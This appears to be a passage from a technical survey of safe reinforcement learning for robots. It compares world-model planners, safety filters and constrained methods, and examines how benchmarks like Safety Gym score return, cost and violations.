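Looking further ahead takes more time and makes safe plans harder to find. If each randomly chosen action near a hazard has a 50% chance of keeping the robot safe, about one ten-step plan in 1,000 is safe, so 500 samples will often contain none. Thomas and colleagues note that a perfect planner can avoid irrecoverable states "with some positive probability" if it looks far enough ahead. For the braking car, which may have to brake fully for 40 steps in a row, that probability could be tiny in the first round of sampling. Later rounds raise it by moving the search towards plans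 that brake harder.

A short horizon is faster to compute but can miss the danger. If the car plans three steps ahead, every plan looks safe until the collision is three steps away, so the planner picks the fastest one. A perfect model doesn't solve this. *SafeDreamer* tested a planner that used the true simulator, looked 15 steps ahead and had no critic, and it struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a cost critic, although the planner also sampled only 150 plans per round.

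To address the objection about long-term reward, later planners add a critic's estimate at the end of each plan, and SPOWL does the same for cost. This lets SPOWL keep its plans to three steps, which saves time. But the critic learns from the same data as a policy would, and its errors can make the filter too strict or too loose. SPOWL still needs more computation than a model-free method, and *SafeDreamer* offers its trained policy for robots that must act before a planner could finish.

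### Planners of 2026

Discarding plans does not tell the planner how to make an unsafe one safe. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, instead makes safety a constraint on the search. A network estimates the distance to the nearest hazard, and $h$ is that distance minus a safety margin. Each step of a plan must satisfy

$$h_{k+1}\ge 0.95\,h_k$$

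so the robot may use up at most 5% of its remaining distance per step. At 1 m from a hazard, with a margin of 20 cm, it may move at most 4 cm closer. The algorithm starts from a sampled plan, replaces the model with a linear approximation around it, and solves for a better plan that meets the constraint. It repeats this up to 40 times.

The new planner learned its model from a fixed dataset. In the main comparison, on two navigation tasks, 21% of its episodes ended in a violation, compared with 25% for each of two sampling planners that discarded unsafe plans and had the same computing time. The difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when Younger included models trained with other settings. Without a sampled plan to start from, the new planner failed in 58% of episodes.

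It was also slow, taking 0.4 to 0.7 s per action for ten-step plans and 2.2 to 3.6 s for plans of 20 or 30 steps. A sampling planner with 512 plans per round took 0.03 s for ten steps. That is fast enough for the braking car, which acts every 0.1 s, but not for the real race car in the SOOPER experiments, which chose an action about every 0.017 s.

In the experiments, filters failed mostly when the planner found no plan that met the safety condition in the model and carried out an unsafe one. For every planner, between 93% and 98% of violations came within ten steps of a plan that had failed the condition. A violation followed only about once in 2,000 steps after a plan that met the condition, compared with once in 30 after one that did not.

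A stricter filter can therefore cause more violations. On the task with more obstacles, widening the safety margin from zero to 10 or 20 cm cut the new planner's violation rate from 37% to 13%. At 50 cm, the rate rose to 43%, and the algorithm could find no safe plan near its current one on 26% of steps. These rates come from only 30 episodes each, but the sampling planners followed the same pattern.

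Other recent designs correct unsafe actions instead of discarding whole plans. In *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026), a sampling planner proposes an action and a separate optimisation adjusts it to meet a safety condition. If the planner does not account for this adjustment, the robot may not follow the predicted path. *Exact-Safe MPPI* (2026) therefore applies the correction to every sampled plan during the search, so that the planner compares the movements the robot would make.

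In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) use an ordinary cross-entropy planner with a separate filter, and the system brakes whenever the filter rejects the planner's action. Younger also proposes switching to a backup controller when no safe plan is available. Braking may be enough for a slow wheeled robot, but a walking robot that stops in mid-stride can fall over.

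## How reward and violations are measured

The experiments so far measure safety violations in different ways. Younger reports the share of episodes that ended in a violation, Liu and colleagues count violations in the first 10,000 steps of training, and Spoor and colleagues average the cost over the last 5% of training. The same two agents can rank in opposite orders under two such measures.

Measuring the learned model's accuracy cannot replace measuring reward and violations. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can contain enough information to predict reward but lack a detail that distinguishes a safe action from an unsafe one. Researchers therefore have to measure what the agent does outside its model.

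### What each measure hides

Suppose two robots train for 1,000 episodes and both end with a return of 100. Robot A crashes in each of its first 200 episodes and never again. Robot B crashes in 5% of its episodes throughout training.

The final return and the final episode cost describe the finished policy, averaged over test episodes or the last few training episodes. If each crash costs 1, A's final cost is 0 and B's is 0.05, so A looks safer. These measures suit a robot that learns in a simulator and only later works among people, but they leave out what happened during training. In one experiment by Latyshev and colleagues, CPO agents trained on a four-legged robot for 5 million steps and finished with a cost and a return of zero, but they accumulated a total cost of about 112,000 during training.

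B does better on cumulative violations, with 50 crashes to A's 200, but this ranking depends on when training stops. After 10,000 episodes, A would still have 200 crashes and B would have about 500.

The cost rate is the total cost so far divided by the number of steps so far, which makes runs of different lengths easier to compare. But it falls during a long stretch without accidents, which can obscure how many happened earlier. If an agent crashes 200 times in its first 1,000 episodes and never again, its cost rate after 10,000 episodes of the same length is a tenth of what it was after 1,000.

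A plot of return against cumulative violations, with violations on the horizontal axis instead of time, shows how many accidents an agent had before it became good at the task. An agent that avoids accidents by standing still can't look good on this plot, because its return never rises. The plot doesn't show how fast an agent learns, so two agents can trace the same curve even if one needs ten times as much experience.

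The last measure is the curve of the best attainable return at each level of cost:

$$R^*(c)=\max_\pi\{J(\pi): J_c(\pi)\le c\}$$

Nobody knows the exact trade-off curve between return and cost for a complex robot. Researchers approximate it by training with many penalties or limits and keeping the policies that no other policy beats on both return and cost. If two policies are on the curve, an agent can pick one of them at random at the start of each episode. Its average return and cost then lie on the straight line between the two policies, so the true curve is never below that line. The curve describes only finished policies, so it doesn't show how hard it is to get a method to produce a policy at a chosen point.

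Averages also don't show how much results vary. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, part of the documentation for a safe reinforcement learning library, plots the spread of episode returns and costs over five runs per method. PPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more reward than P3O, which raises its penalty while the policy exceeds the limit, but P3O's costs varied less. The plots omit points more than three standard deviations from the average, which is an odd choice for a study of safety because those points may include the worst episodes.

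### Falls and hazard zones

Counting violations per episode can understate the difference between two robots when a fall ends the episode, as it does for the MuJoCo robots in SMBPO's experiments. Each episode then contains at most one violation, and a robot that falls early also restarts early, which gives it more chances to fall. Suppose one robot falls every 100 steps, while another's episodes all last 1,000 steps and half of them end in a fall. The first robot falls twice as often per episode but 20 times as often per step, with 1,000 falls over 100,000 steps compared with the second robot's 50.

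*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) describes OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a set of navigation tasks in which accidents don't end the episode. A simple point robot, a wheeled car or a four-legged robot called Doggo has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazard zones, fragile vases, pillars, moving objects and the wrong buttons. The layout changes at random every episode. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the episode's cost, whatever the robot touches. The usual cost limit is 25 per episode.

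A hazard zone is a circle on the ground that the robot can drive through. Each step inside it adds 1 to the cost, so a crossing that takes 20 steps has a cost of 20, and a robot moving at half the speed accumulates 40 on the same route. A limit of 25 could therefore allow one fast crossing or 25 brief knocks against vases. Neither is much like a humanoid falling over, so a limit of 25 falls would be a very different constraint.

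*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended these tasks with new robots, more realistic images, multiple agents and speed limits for the MuJoCo robots. In the speed tasks, it defines the cost as the robot's speed over the ground. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) assigns a cost of 1 to every step above the speed limit. A robot that spends 500 steps at 1 m/s and 500 at 3 m/s meets a limit of 2 m/s on its average speed, but commits 500 violations if the same limit applies to each step.

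### The scoring rules of 2019

Ray and colleagues proposed three measures for Safety Gym: the average return of an episode, its average cost, and the cost rate $\rho_c$ over the whole of training. They called the choice of cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial". One argument for it is a simple check. If episodes last $T$ steps on average, the average training episode met the limit whenever

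$$\rho_c\,T\le d$$

With $d=25$ and $T=1000$, the cost rate must be at most 0.025. Over the 10 million training steps for the point and car robots, that limit still allows 250,000 unsafe steps.

The cost rate counts all costs rather than only those above the limit, on the grounds that equal totals usually mean equal risk. It has two acknowledged weaknesses. Averaging over a very long run can hide high costs at the start, and a policy that alternates between costs of 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as one with a constant cost of 25.

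Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the cost limit below every agent that meets it. Among agents that meet it after the same amount of training, one dominates another if it is better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other measure. Under the first rule, a robot with a return of 20 and a cost of 26, slightly over the limit, ranks below a robot that never moves. They present these as common rules and accept that others may suit other situations.

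For comparisons across tasks, they divided each score by that of PPO trained without any constraint:

$$\bar J_r=\frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}},\qquad \bar M_c=\frac{\max(0,\,J_c-d)}{J_c^{\text{PPO}}-d},\qquad \bar\rho_c=\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{\text{PPO}}}$$

If PPO has a cost of 75 and the limit is 25, an agent with a cost of 30 gets a violation score of 0.1. An agent with a cost of 20 gets 0, so being below the limit on one task cannot offset an excess on another. The results below are averages over 18 tasks with three runs each. TRPO is a predecessor of PPO that limits each policy update with a trust region.

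| Method | Return | Violation score | Cost rate | Return on Doggo tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 0.688 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.552 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.054 |

CPO ranks below both Lagrangian methods because it far exceeded the limit, even though its return was more than twice theirs. Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has both a higher return and a higher cost rate than PPO-Lagrangian.

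The averages also hide a failure on one robot. PPO-Lagrangian's return of 0.24 is the average of about 0.35 on the point robot, 0.37 on the car and zero on Doggo. Its cost rate was lowest on Doggo, at 0.218, so Doggo would look like its best result if cost rate were the only measure.

Ray and colleagues expected model-free methods that don't store their experience to keep performing poorly on cost rate, so they found model-based methods particularly interesting.

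### How later benchmarks changed the rules

Much of the later work dropped the measure of safety during training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compare only the return and cost of the final policy. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) lets researchers study exploration during training but leaves it out of its own experiments. Latyshev and colleagues still report all three of the 2019 measures.

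Tomilin and colleagues argue that the benchmarks are too slow because their simulators run on CPUs, so researchers can't do enough repeated runs or search thoroughly for good settings. Their alternative, CRAX, runs on GPUs, and training on it is up to 200 times faster. They used it to compare seven safe reinforcement learning methods, including PPO with a plain cost penalty, and found that none was best on every task.

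Their summary score keeps the hard cost cutoff used in 2019. A method wins a task if it has the highest reward among those with a final cost below 25. A method with a cost of 24.9 can therefore win while one with 25.1 cannot, and a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. They report violations during training separately. These are easy to overlook in fast simulation, where each run lasts 500 million steps. Even a cost rate of 0.025 would mean 12.5 million unsafe steps, more than any physical robot would survive.

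### CAP against model-free methods

The results of the 2021 comparison between CAP and three model-free methods depend heavily on how violations are counted. PPO ignores the cost, PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a multiplier on it, and FOCOPS enforces the cost limit while keeping its policy updates within a trust region. Ma and colleagues count each 1,000-step episode as one violation if its total cost exceeds the limit.

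| Task | Method | Training episodes | Final return | Final cost | Violating episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (limit 152) | CAP | 100 | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 100 | 670 | 98 | 0 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 1,437 | 151 | 108 |
| | FOCOPS | 100 | 456 | 85 | 0 |
| | FOCOPS | 1,000 | 1,591 | 160 | 202.8 |
| | PPO | 100 | 670 | 98 | 0 |
| | PPO | 1,000 | 2,791 | 297 | 378 |
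| Car-Racing (limit 0) | CAP | 200 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93.3 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 200 | −3.2 | 0.3 | 101.3 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101.3 |
| | FOCOPS | 200 | 16.2 | 3.9 | 172 |
| | FOCOPS | 1,000 | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 |
| | PPO | 200 | 48.8 | 224.8 | 196 |
| | PPO | 1,000 | 32.7 | 52.0 | 975 |

After 100 episodes on HalfCheetah, CAP has the most violations. The others have none because their agents can't yet run fast enough to break the speed limit. Even PPO, which doesn't account for cost, has none. Its return and cost are identical to those of PPO-Lagrangian, whose multiplier had probably stayed at zero, since no episode had exceeded the limit.

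The order reverses when the methods are compared at equal return. CAP reached a return of about 1,450 with 1.7 violating episodes, while PPO-Lagrangian had 108 by the time it reached the same return. CAP also had a smaller share of episodes with violations, at 1.7% compared with 10.8% for PPO-Lagrangian and 20.3% for FOCOPS.

FOCOPS has the highest return of the constrained methods, but its final cost is 5% over the limit, so it ranks last among them under the 2019 rules. It compares better on the curve of return against cost. With its uncertainty weight fixed at 0.1, CAP had a return of 1,774 at a cost of 180. Choosing at random between that policy and the adaptive one would give a return of about 1,598 at FOCOPS's cost, almost exactly the return FOCOPS achieved. This is not surprising, since both reward and cost on this task depend mostly on speed. The finished policies hardly differ in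 quality, and CAP's advantage is that it needed less experience and fewer violations to learn.

An agent that learns faster also reaches unsafe states sooner. Ma and colleagues ran a planner with a learned model but no cost limit, and it broke the speed limit in 78.7 of its first 100 episodes. That count is a better baseline for judging CAP's safety mechanism than the zero violations of agents that had not learned to run.

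The HalfCheetah cost is a discounted sum of speeds with $\gamma=0.99$, so the first 300 steps carry 95% of the weight. High speeds in the remaining 700 steps would barely raise the cost.

On Car-Racing, PPO-Lagrangian's violation count is 101.3 after both 200 and 1,000 episodes because, as Ma and colleagues explain, it had learned to stay still. Its return of −3.2 is below the 3.9 of a random policy, yet it does very well on several measures. It violated the limit in 10% of its 1,000 episodes, compared with 47% of CAP's 200. It is also the only method in the table whose final cost rounds to zero, so a strict reading of the 2019 rules ranks it first.

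Comparing methods at similar returns avoids this. FOCOPS eventually learned to drive slightly better than CAP, but by then it had had 581 violating episodes, about six times as many as CAP.

Counting violations per episode can also hide improvement when the limit is zero, because a single skid makes the whole episode a violation. PPO skidded in 98% of its first 200 episodes and 97% of the next 800, but its average number of skidding steps per episode fell from 225 to 52.

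### What a fair comparison has to fix

Methods should be compared after the same amount of data, or at several points in training. Ma and colleagues reported results for the model-free methods both at CAP's data budget and at a larger one. The comparison should also include data and violations from before the official start of training, since leaving them out favours methods that rely on them. Recovery RL begins with a stored set of violations, and the ActSafe experiments did not count violations during the first 200,000 steps.

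A fair comparison also requires giving each method the same safety information. SMBPO receives a function that labels any imagined state safe or unsafe, while many constrained methods see only the cost of the states they visit. *SafeDreamer* changed the robot's observations to make them easier for a model to learn and added a rear view to the forward one. It used the same settings in all its experiments, so its own comparisons are fair in this respect, but its scores are not directly comparable with those on the standard version of the task. SafeDreamer also needs episodes of more than 16 steps. Latyshev and colleagues report that it could not begin collecting data on an ant task whose episodes may end earlier, so its near-zero return there does not show how it handles hazards.

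Tuning is harder to equalise across methods. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warned that their results did not show the best each class could do. Tomilin and colleagues searched over settings for every method. Outside a simulator, the search itself causes accidents. If a designer tries ten penalties and each run has 100 accidents, the robot has 1,000 accidents in total, even if the published curve shows only the best run.

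Each method also needs to be tested at several settings, because one penalty or limit gives only one point on the curve of return against cost. On a simple navigation task, Latyshev and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with cost limits of 2 and 25. The first gave a return of 8.5 at a cost of 13.5, and the second gave 14.5 at 19.7. Another method with a return of 12 at a cost of 17 would not be clearly better or worse than either, because in each comparison the higher return comes with a higher cost. To compare a fixed penalty with a cost limit, an experimenter should vary both and compare returns where the costs match.

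Finally, a comparison needs enough training runs, each with a different random seed. Ray and colleagues used three. Tomilin and colleagues used ten, after finding that the uncertainty in their averages shrank quickly up to five runs and slowly after that. Standard statistics predict this pattern. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of $s$, the 95% confidence interval for the average extends about $2.5s$ either side with three runs, $1.2s$ with five and $0.7s$ with ten. The CAP table gives no spread for HalfCheetah or Car-Racing, so it is unclear whether the gap between 93.3 and 101.3 violating episodes is due to chance, though chance is much less likely to explain the gap between 1.7 and 108.

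Estimating how often rare accidents happen takes far more test episodes than estimating average return. Tomilin and colleagues evaluate each final policy over 128 episodes, which is plenty to estimate an average cost near 25. But if a robot completes 128 episodes without a fall, its true fall rate could be as high as 2.3% per episode, at 95% confidence. Showing that it falls less than once in 1,000 episodes would take about 3,000 episodes without a fall.

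## What the comparisons with constrained methods found

In its original test, SMBPO had far fewer violations than several methods built to satisfy a constraint. But it was also the only one of these safety methods that used a learned model, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the penalty. Later experiments partly separate the effect of the penalty from that of the model.

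### The 2021 experiment

Thomas and colleagues ran SMBPO and six other algorithms on the Hopper, Cheetah-no-flip, Ant and Humanoid tasks. They trained each algorithm with five random seeds and plotted return against the total number of violations.

| Algorithm | Learned model | What discourages accidents |
|---|---|---|
| SMBPO | Yes | Terminal cost C |
| MBPO | Yes | Nothing (C = 0) |
| MBPO with alive bonus | Yes | Loss of the bonus after a fall |
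| Lagrangian relaxation | No | Multiplier on estimated risk |
| RCPO | No | Reward reduced by estimated risk |
| SQRL | No | Multiplier on risk, and a filter that rejects risky actions |
| Recovery RL (model-free version) | No | Recovery policy that takes over when risk is high |

SMBPO reached similar or better returns than the four model-free methods with "a fraction of the violations". MBPO needed about as little experience as SMBPO but had more violations. Thomas and colleagues present these results as curves and do not give violation counts or the size of that fraction.

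The comparison with MBPO tests the penalty most directly. Both algorithms use the same model and detect falls in imagined rollouts, and they differ only in the value they assign to a fall, which is 0 in MBPO and $-C/(1-\gamma)$ in SMBPO. However, MBPO is a weak baseline, since without a penalty a robot that can't yet walk may get a higher return by falling.

MBPO with the alive bonus is a harder test for SMBPO than plain MBPO, because the bonus acts as a moderate fixed penalty. If this version had done as well as SMBPO, the formula for $C$ would have added little. Thomas and colleagues comment only on plain MBPO, and the half-cheetah task had no bonus to restore.

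### What the model-free rivals lacked

A learned model can reduce violations by speeding up learning, without making the agent's behaviour any safer during that time. Suppose two agents fall in half of their episodes until they have learned to walk, and never afterwards. If one has a model and learns in 100 episodes while the other needs 1,000, the first falls 50 times and the second 500. On a plot of return against violations, the first agent looks ten times safer, although both were equally likely to fall in any episode while learning.

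SMBPO could also learn from imagined falls, because its designer supplied a function to label them, while the model-free methods learned only from real episodes. This helps SMBPO when such a function is easy to write. But a Lagrangian method with the same model could use the same labels, so this is not an advantage of penalties over constraints.

The tuning may have favoured Recovery RL over the other constrained methods. Thomas and colleagues chose the discount factor and risk threshold to suit Recovery RL, then used the same values for Lagrangian relaxation, SQRL and RCPO. With those values, an exact risk critic flags an inevitable fall at most three steps ahead, while SMBPO's rollouts cover ten steps. However, they tried more settings for the constrained methods, with nine combinations of discount factor and risk threshold and four values for each multiplier, compared with two rollout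 lengths for SMBPO.

Thomas and colleagues compared SMBPO with only the model-free version of Recovery RL. Another version plans its recoveries with a model, and including it would have shown how SMBPO compares with a constrained method that can look ahead. They also left out a method that uses a deliberately pessimistic safety critic, because its code was not public.

SMBPO also needed a lot of computing to reduce accidents. A single run of SMBPO or MBPO took up to 72 hours on one graphics processor. That time is well spent if each fall damages a robot, but it matters to a designer who needs many runs to choose other settings.

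### Penalties without a learned model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022) compares a model-free method that uses a penalty with SMBPO, Lagrangian relaxation and RCPO on the same four tasks. If the model were the whole explanation, this method should do no better than the constrained ones.

Their agent trains a classifier to tell actions in episodes that ended in a violation from actions drawn from all episodes. If the classifier's output for an action is $F$, the estimated risk is

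$$p=\frac{F}{1-F}$$

An output of 0.2 gives a risk of 0.25, and the maximum output, 0.5, gives a risk of 1. The agent's reward falls by $\lambda p$ at each step, much as in RCPO.

Zhang and Guo also derive a sufficient value of $\lambda$. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, $\gamma=0.99$, and a robot falls after 100 steps. Zhang and Guo assume that its risk rises steadily over those steps, here from 0 to 1. With a risk threshold of 0.5, the formula requires $\lambda$ to exceed 5.3. At that value, the discounted penalties over the last 50 steps cancel all the reward the robot could have earned over all 100 steps. The assumption is strong, since a robot can walk well for 95 steps, with little increase in risk, and then trip.

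The method performed about as well as SMBPO and much better than the other model-free methods. It did better than SMBPO on Hopper and Humanoid and slightly worse on Ant and Cheetah-no-flip. Apparently, an agent can match SMBPO without a learned model, so lacking one may not be the only reason the methods compared with SMBPO in 2021 did badly. Another possible reason is that their risk critics predicted only a few steps ahead, whereas this method's classifier learns from whole episodes.

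However, Zhang and Guo's method, unlike SMBPO, ends an episode as soon as the estimated risk exceeds the threshold, before the robot has fallen. In a simulator, the robot then restarts in a safe position and no violation occurs, but a real robot that is already toppling would still hit the ground. The violation counts of the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues ran a better controlled test of the penalty on a Safety Gym navigation task. In their version, PointGoal1-Hard, touching a hazard ends the episode with a reward of −1. Ordinary TRPO learns from that reward. TRPO-Minmax differs only in replacing the −1 with a penalty equal to the range of the agent's value estimates. They ran CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of zero, the best limit they found. They trained each method ten times, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

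TRPO, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian all learned to collect reward quickly, but many of their episodes ended early in a collision. TRPO-Minmax had a much lower failure rate but also a lower return. Nangue Tasse and colleagues attribute the lower return to the reward for moving towards the goal, which favours direct routes. They again show only curves and give no numerical failure rates or returns.

Because TRPO and TRPO-Minmax differ only in the penalty, this is good evidence that a larger penalty can prevent collisions without a learned model. It is weaker evidence about constrained methods. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO used Ray and colleagues' code, whose own tasks continue after a collision. On PointGoal1-Hard, an episode's cost is at most 1, so the Lagrange multiplier must be much larger to deter the agent equally.

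The ranking of the baselines suggests this may have been a problem. TRPO-Lagrangian accumulated more failures than CPO, a result Nangue Tasse and colleagues call consistent with the earlier benchmark. But in that benchmark, TRPO-Lagrangian's cost rate, averaged over 18 tasks, was less than half of CPO's. A multiplier that started higher or rose faster might have narrowed the gap with TRPO-Minmax.

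### Learned models with a constraint

*SafeDreamer* covers methods that use both a learned model and a constraint, a combination missing from the 2021 experiment. Its baselines include three such methods: LAMBDA, MBPPO-Lagrangian and Safe SLAC, which applies a Lagrange multiplier to a model learned from images. The researchers lowered the cost limit of every baseline from the usual 25 to 2 and ran each experiment five times.

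On five camera-based tasks, SafeDreamer's trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost. Safe SLAC's cost stopped falling at a level the researchers attribute to errors in its model. MBPPO-Lagrangian, which they tested on sensor readings instead of images, stopped gaining reward once its cost was fairly low. A learned model and a multiplier are therefore not enough by themselves to achieve high reward with almost no cost. SafeDreamer builds on a newer model, DreamerV3, so the differences could come from the quality of the model as much as from how each method handles the constraint.

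The comparison with DreamerV3 itself, which ignores cost, shows more directly how much return is lost in exchange for safety. On Car-Racing, where the cost counts skidding steps, SafeDreamer cut the average cost per episode from 580 to 0.04, and its return was only 1.5% lower (763 compared with 775). On FormulaOne, where a car has to avoid barriers and fences, it cut the cost from 56.4 to 0.43, but its return was 21% lower.

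SafeDreamer was also compared with PPO on the driving simulator MetaDrive, where PPO used a shaped reward, presumably one that subtracts a penalty for accidents. SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten test drives at an average cost of 2.2, while PPO arrived 72% of the time at a cost of 14.1. This comparison has the same flaw as SMBPO's, in that only one method has a learned model, but here it is the constrained method.

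### The price of safety on seven tasks

The most detailed figures come from Latyshev and colleagues' 2025 comparison of SPOWL with six baselines. SPOWL's learned model is based on that of TD-MPC2, a planner that ignores cost, so TD-MPC2 is the reference point here, as MBPO was for SMBPO. The table shows return and episode cost after 5 million steps, and the proportion by which SPOWL's return was lower than TD-MPC2's.

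| Task | TD-MPC2: return / cost | SPOWL: return / cost | Return given up | SafeDreamer: return / cost | PPO-Lagrangian, limit 25: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 2% | 12.0 / 10.3 | 14.5 / 19.7 |
| PointGoal2 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 50% | 5.2 / 0 | 2.0 / 33.7 |
| PointPush1 | 20.8 / 34.2 | 18.7 / 1.8 | 10% | 12.5 / 7.3 | 4.4 / 24.2 |
| PointButton1 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 70% | 0.1 / 0.3 | 3.7 / 33.6 |
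| CarGoal1 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 10% | 6.6 / 0 | 18.4 / 30.5 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 27.9 / 72.6 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 32% | 1.1 / 0 | 0 / 21.8 |
| AntGoal1 | 61.0 / 70.9 | 38.9 / 2.0 | 36% | 0.2 / 0 | 5.1 / 23.6 |

SPOWL's final cost was at least 94% below TD-MPC2's on every task, but its return was also 2% to 70% lower. The loss of return was greatest on the tasks where TD-MPC2, which is unconstrained, was most dangerous. SPOWL gave up at most 10% of the return on the three tasks where TD-MPC2's cost was below 55, and between 32% and 70% on the four where it was above 70. This is probably because the robot can steer round a few hazards with little delay, while a crowded layout forces it to take long detours or wait. The comparison covers only seven tasks with different robots, so the pattern may not hold more generally.

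SPOWL reduced cost by less over the whole of training than at the end. On PointGoal1, its cost rate was 0.0133 per step, compared with 0.0515 for TD-MPC2. Over 5 million steps, the total cost was about 66,500 instead of 257,500, a reduction of 74%, while the final cost was 97% lower. Across the seven tasks, the reduction in total training cost ranged from 57% on DoggoGoal1 to 83% on PointGoal2. Tens of thousands of unsafe steps would still be far too many for a robot that learns in the real world.

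These results do not test a heavy terminal penalty. SPOWL trains its policy with a multiplier and filters its plans, and hazards in these tasks do not end the episode. Neither Latyshev and colleagues nor *SafeDreamer* included SMBPO among the baselines. Liu and colleagues' comparison of a filter with fixed penalties is closer to a direct test, because both methods used a learned model.

### When competitors run each other's methods

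Latyshev and colleagues ran the baselines themselves, and SafeDreamer did much worse in their runs than in its developers' runs. *SafeDreamer* reports that its method matched DreamerV3's reward on PointGoal1 with almost no safety cost when it learned from images. With sensor readings, it reports higher rewards and lower costs than competing methods on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. In the SPOWL comparison, which used only sensor readings, SafeDreamer's return was less than half of SPOWL's on PointGoal1 and about a fifth of it on CarGoal1.

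Part of the difference may come from the observations, which SafeDreamer's developers had changed to make them easier to model. SafeDreamer's runs on PointGoal1 also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.5 around the average cost of 10.3, so some may have reached almost zero cost while others did badly. SPOWL's scores come only from its developers, so another group might find them just as hard to reproduce.

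The model-free methods had a different handicap, which was short training. They ran for five million steps, half of what Ray and colleagues gave their point and car robots. In the much longer runs of Spoor and colleagues, PPO with an adjusted multiplier reached a return of 22.8 on PointGoal with a cost limit of 25, compared with 14.5 in this comparison. The extra training brought its return close to SPOWL's, but its cost was 25.5, compared with 1.5 for SPOWL.

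Latyshev and colleagues also lowered PPO-Lagrangian's cost limit from 25 to 2 to see whether a stricter limit would make it safe. They conclude that this version performed worst on both reward and safety. Their table supports the claim about reward better than the claim about safety, because the stricter limit reduced return on nearly every task but also lowered the final cost on four of the seven tasks and the cost rate on six. On PointGoal1, the stricter limit made the agent safer but reduced its return by about 40%, and its final cost was still far above 2.

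Judging by the table, SPOWL learned much more than its rivals within 5 million steps while keeping its final costs low. Both return and cost matter in this comparison. On PointButton1, CVPO, another model-free constrained method, had a slightly higher return than SPOWL (10.1 versus 10.0) but a much higher cost (53.6 versus 5.4).

### Robot arms and human judgements

By 2026, several groups were combining learned models with explicit safety mechanisms for robot arms. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) is close to the baseline that SMBPO's experiment lacked. Like Recovery RL, it has a task policy and a recovery policy, but it adds a learned model that predicts the next $H$ steps. Its constraint limits the discounted probability of a violation within those steps. The method trains both policies and the model on recorded demonstrations, including demonstrations of failures, before the robot starts practising.

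*SafeDojo* (2026) applies safe reinforcement learning to robot policies that take camera images and spoken or written instructions as input. The policy trains in a learned model that also supplies the progress and safety signals, so the designer doesn't have to write a function that labels unsafe states. In tests on a physical robot, SafeDojo had the best average results for completing tasks and for completing them safely. This is evidence that training in a learned model can carry over to real robots. However, these tests measured the success rates of a finished policy, whereas SMBPO was designed to reduce violations during training.

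Wrong predictions remain a problem even after training. *When World Models Lie* (2026) tests a safety mechanism that updates its estimate of danger whenever the model's predictions are wrong. On a simulated Franka arm, the mechanism had the fewest failures of the methods compared and a similar success rate. When the model was made less reliable, for instance by delaying its observations by up to four steps, the mechanism had the highest success rate and was much safer than LatentSafe and AcoFi, two other mechanisms that use learned models.

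The model for the Franka arm was trained on 3,000 scripted trajectories, of which 1,286 ended in failure. Those failures were harmless in a simulator, but on a real arm someone would have to cause them or find recordings of them.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, let people decide how bad an accident is. A person drives a car in a learned simulator for a few minutes, crashes included, then compares pairs of short clips and says whether safety was the reason for each choice. The system converts each answer into a label $\mu$ between 0 and 1 and learns a reward that predicts these labels. For a single pair, the best fit makes the total rewards of the two clips differ by

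$$\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

An ordinary preference, with $\mu=0.75$, is best fit by a reward difference of 1.1 between the two clips. A preference given for safety reasons, with $\mu=1$, has no finite best fit, so training keeps lowering the unsafe clip's reward relative to the other's, which amounts to a heavy penalty.

In experiments with real users on simulated car racing, these safety reasons could make driving significantly safer, but they sometimes reduced performance or worsened another aspect of safety. Kazantzidis and colleagues point out that constrained methods usually need the designer to provide a reward function, whereas their system does not.
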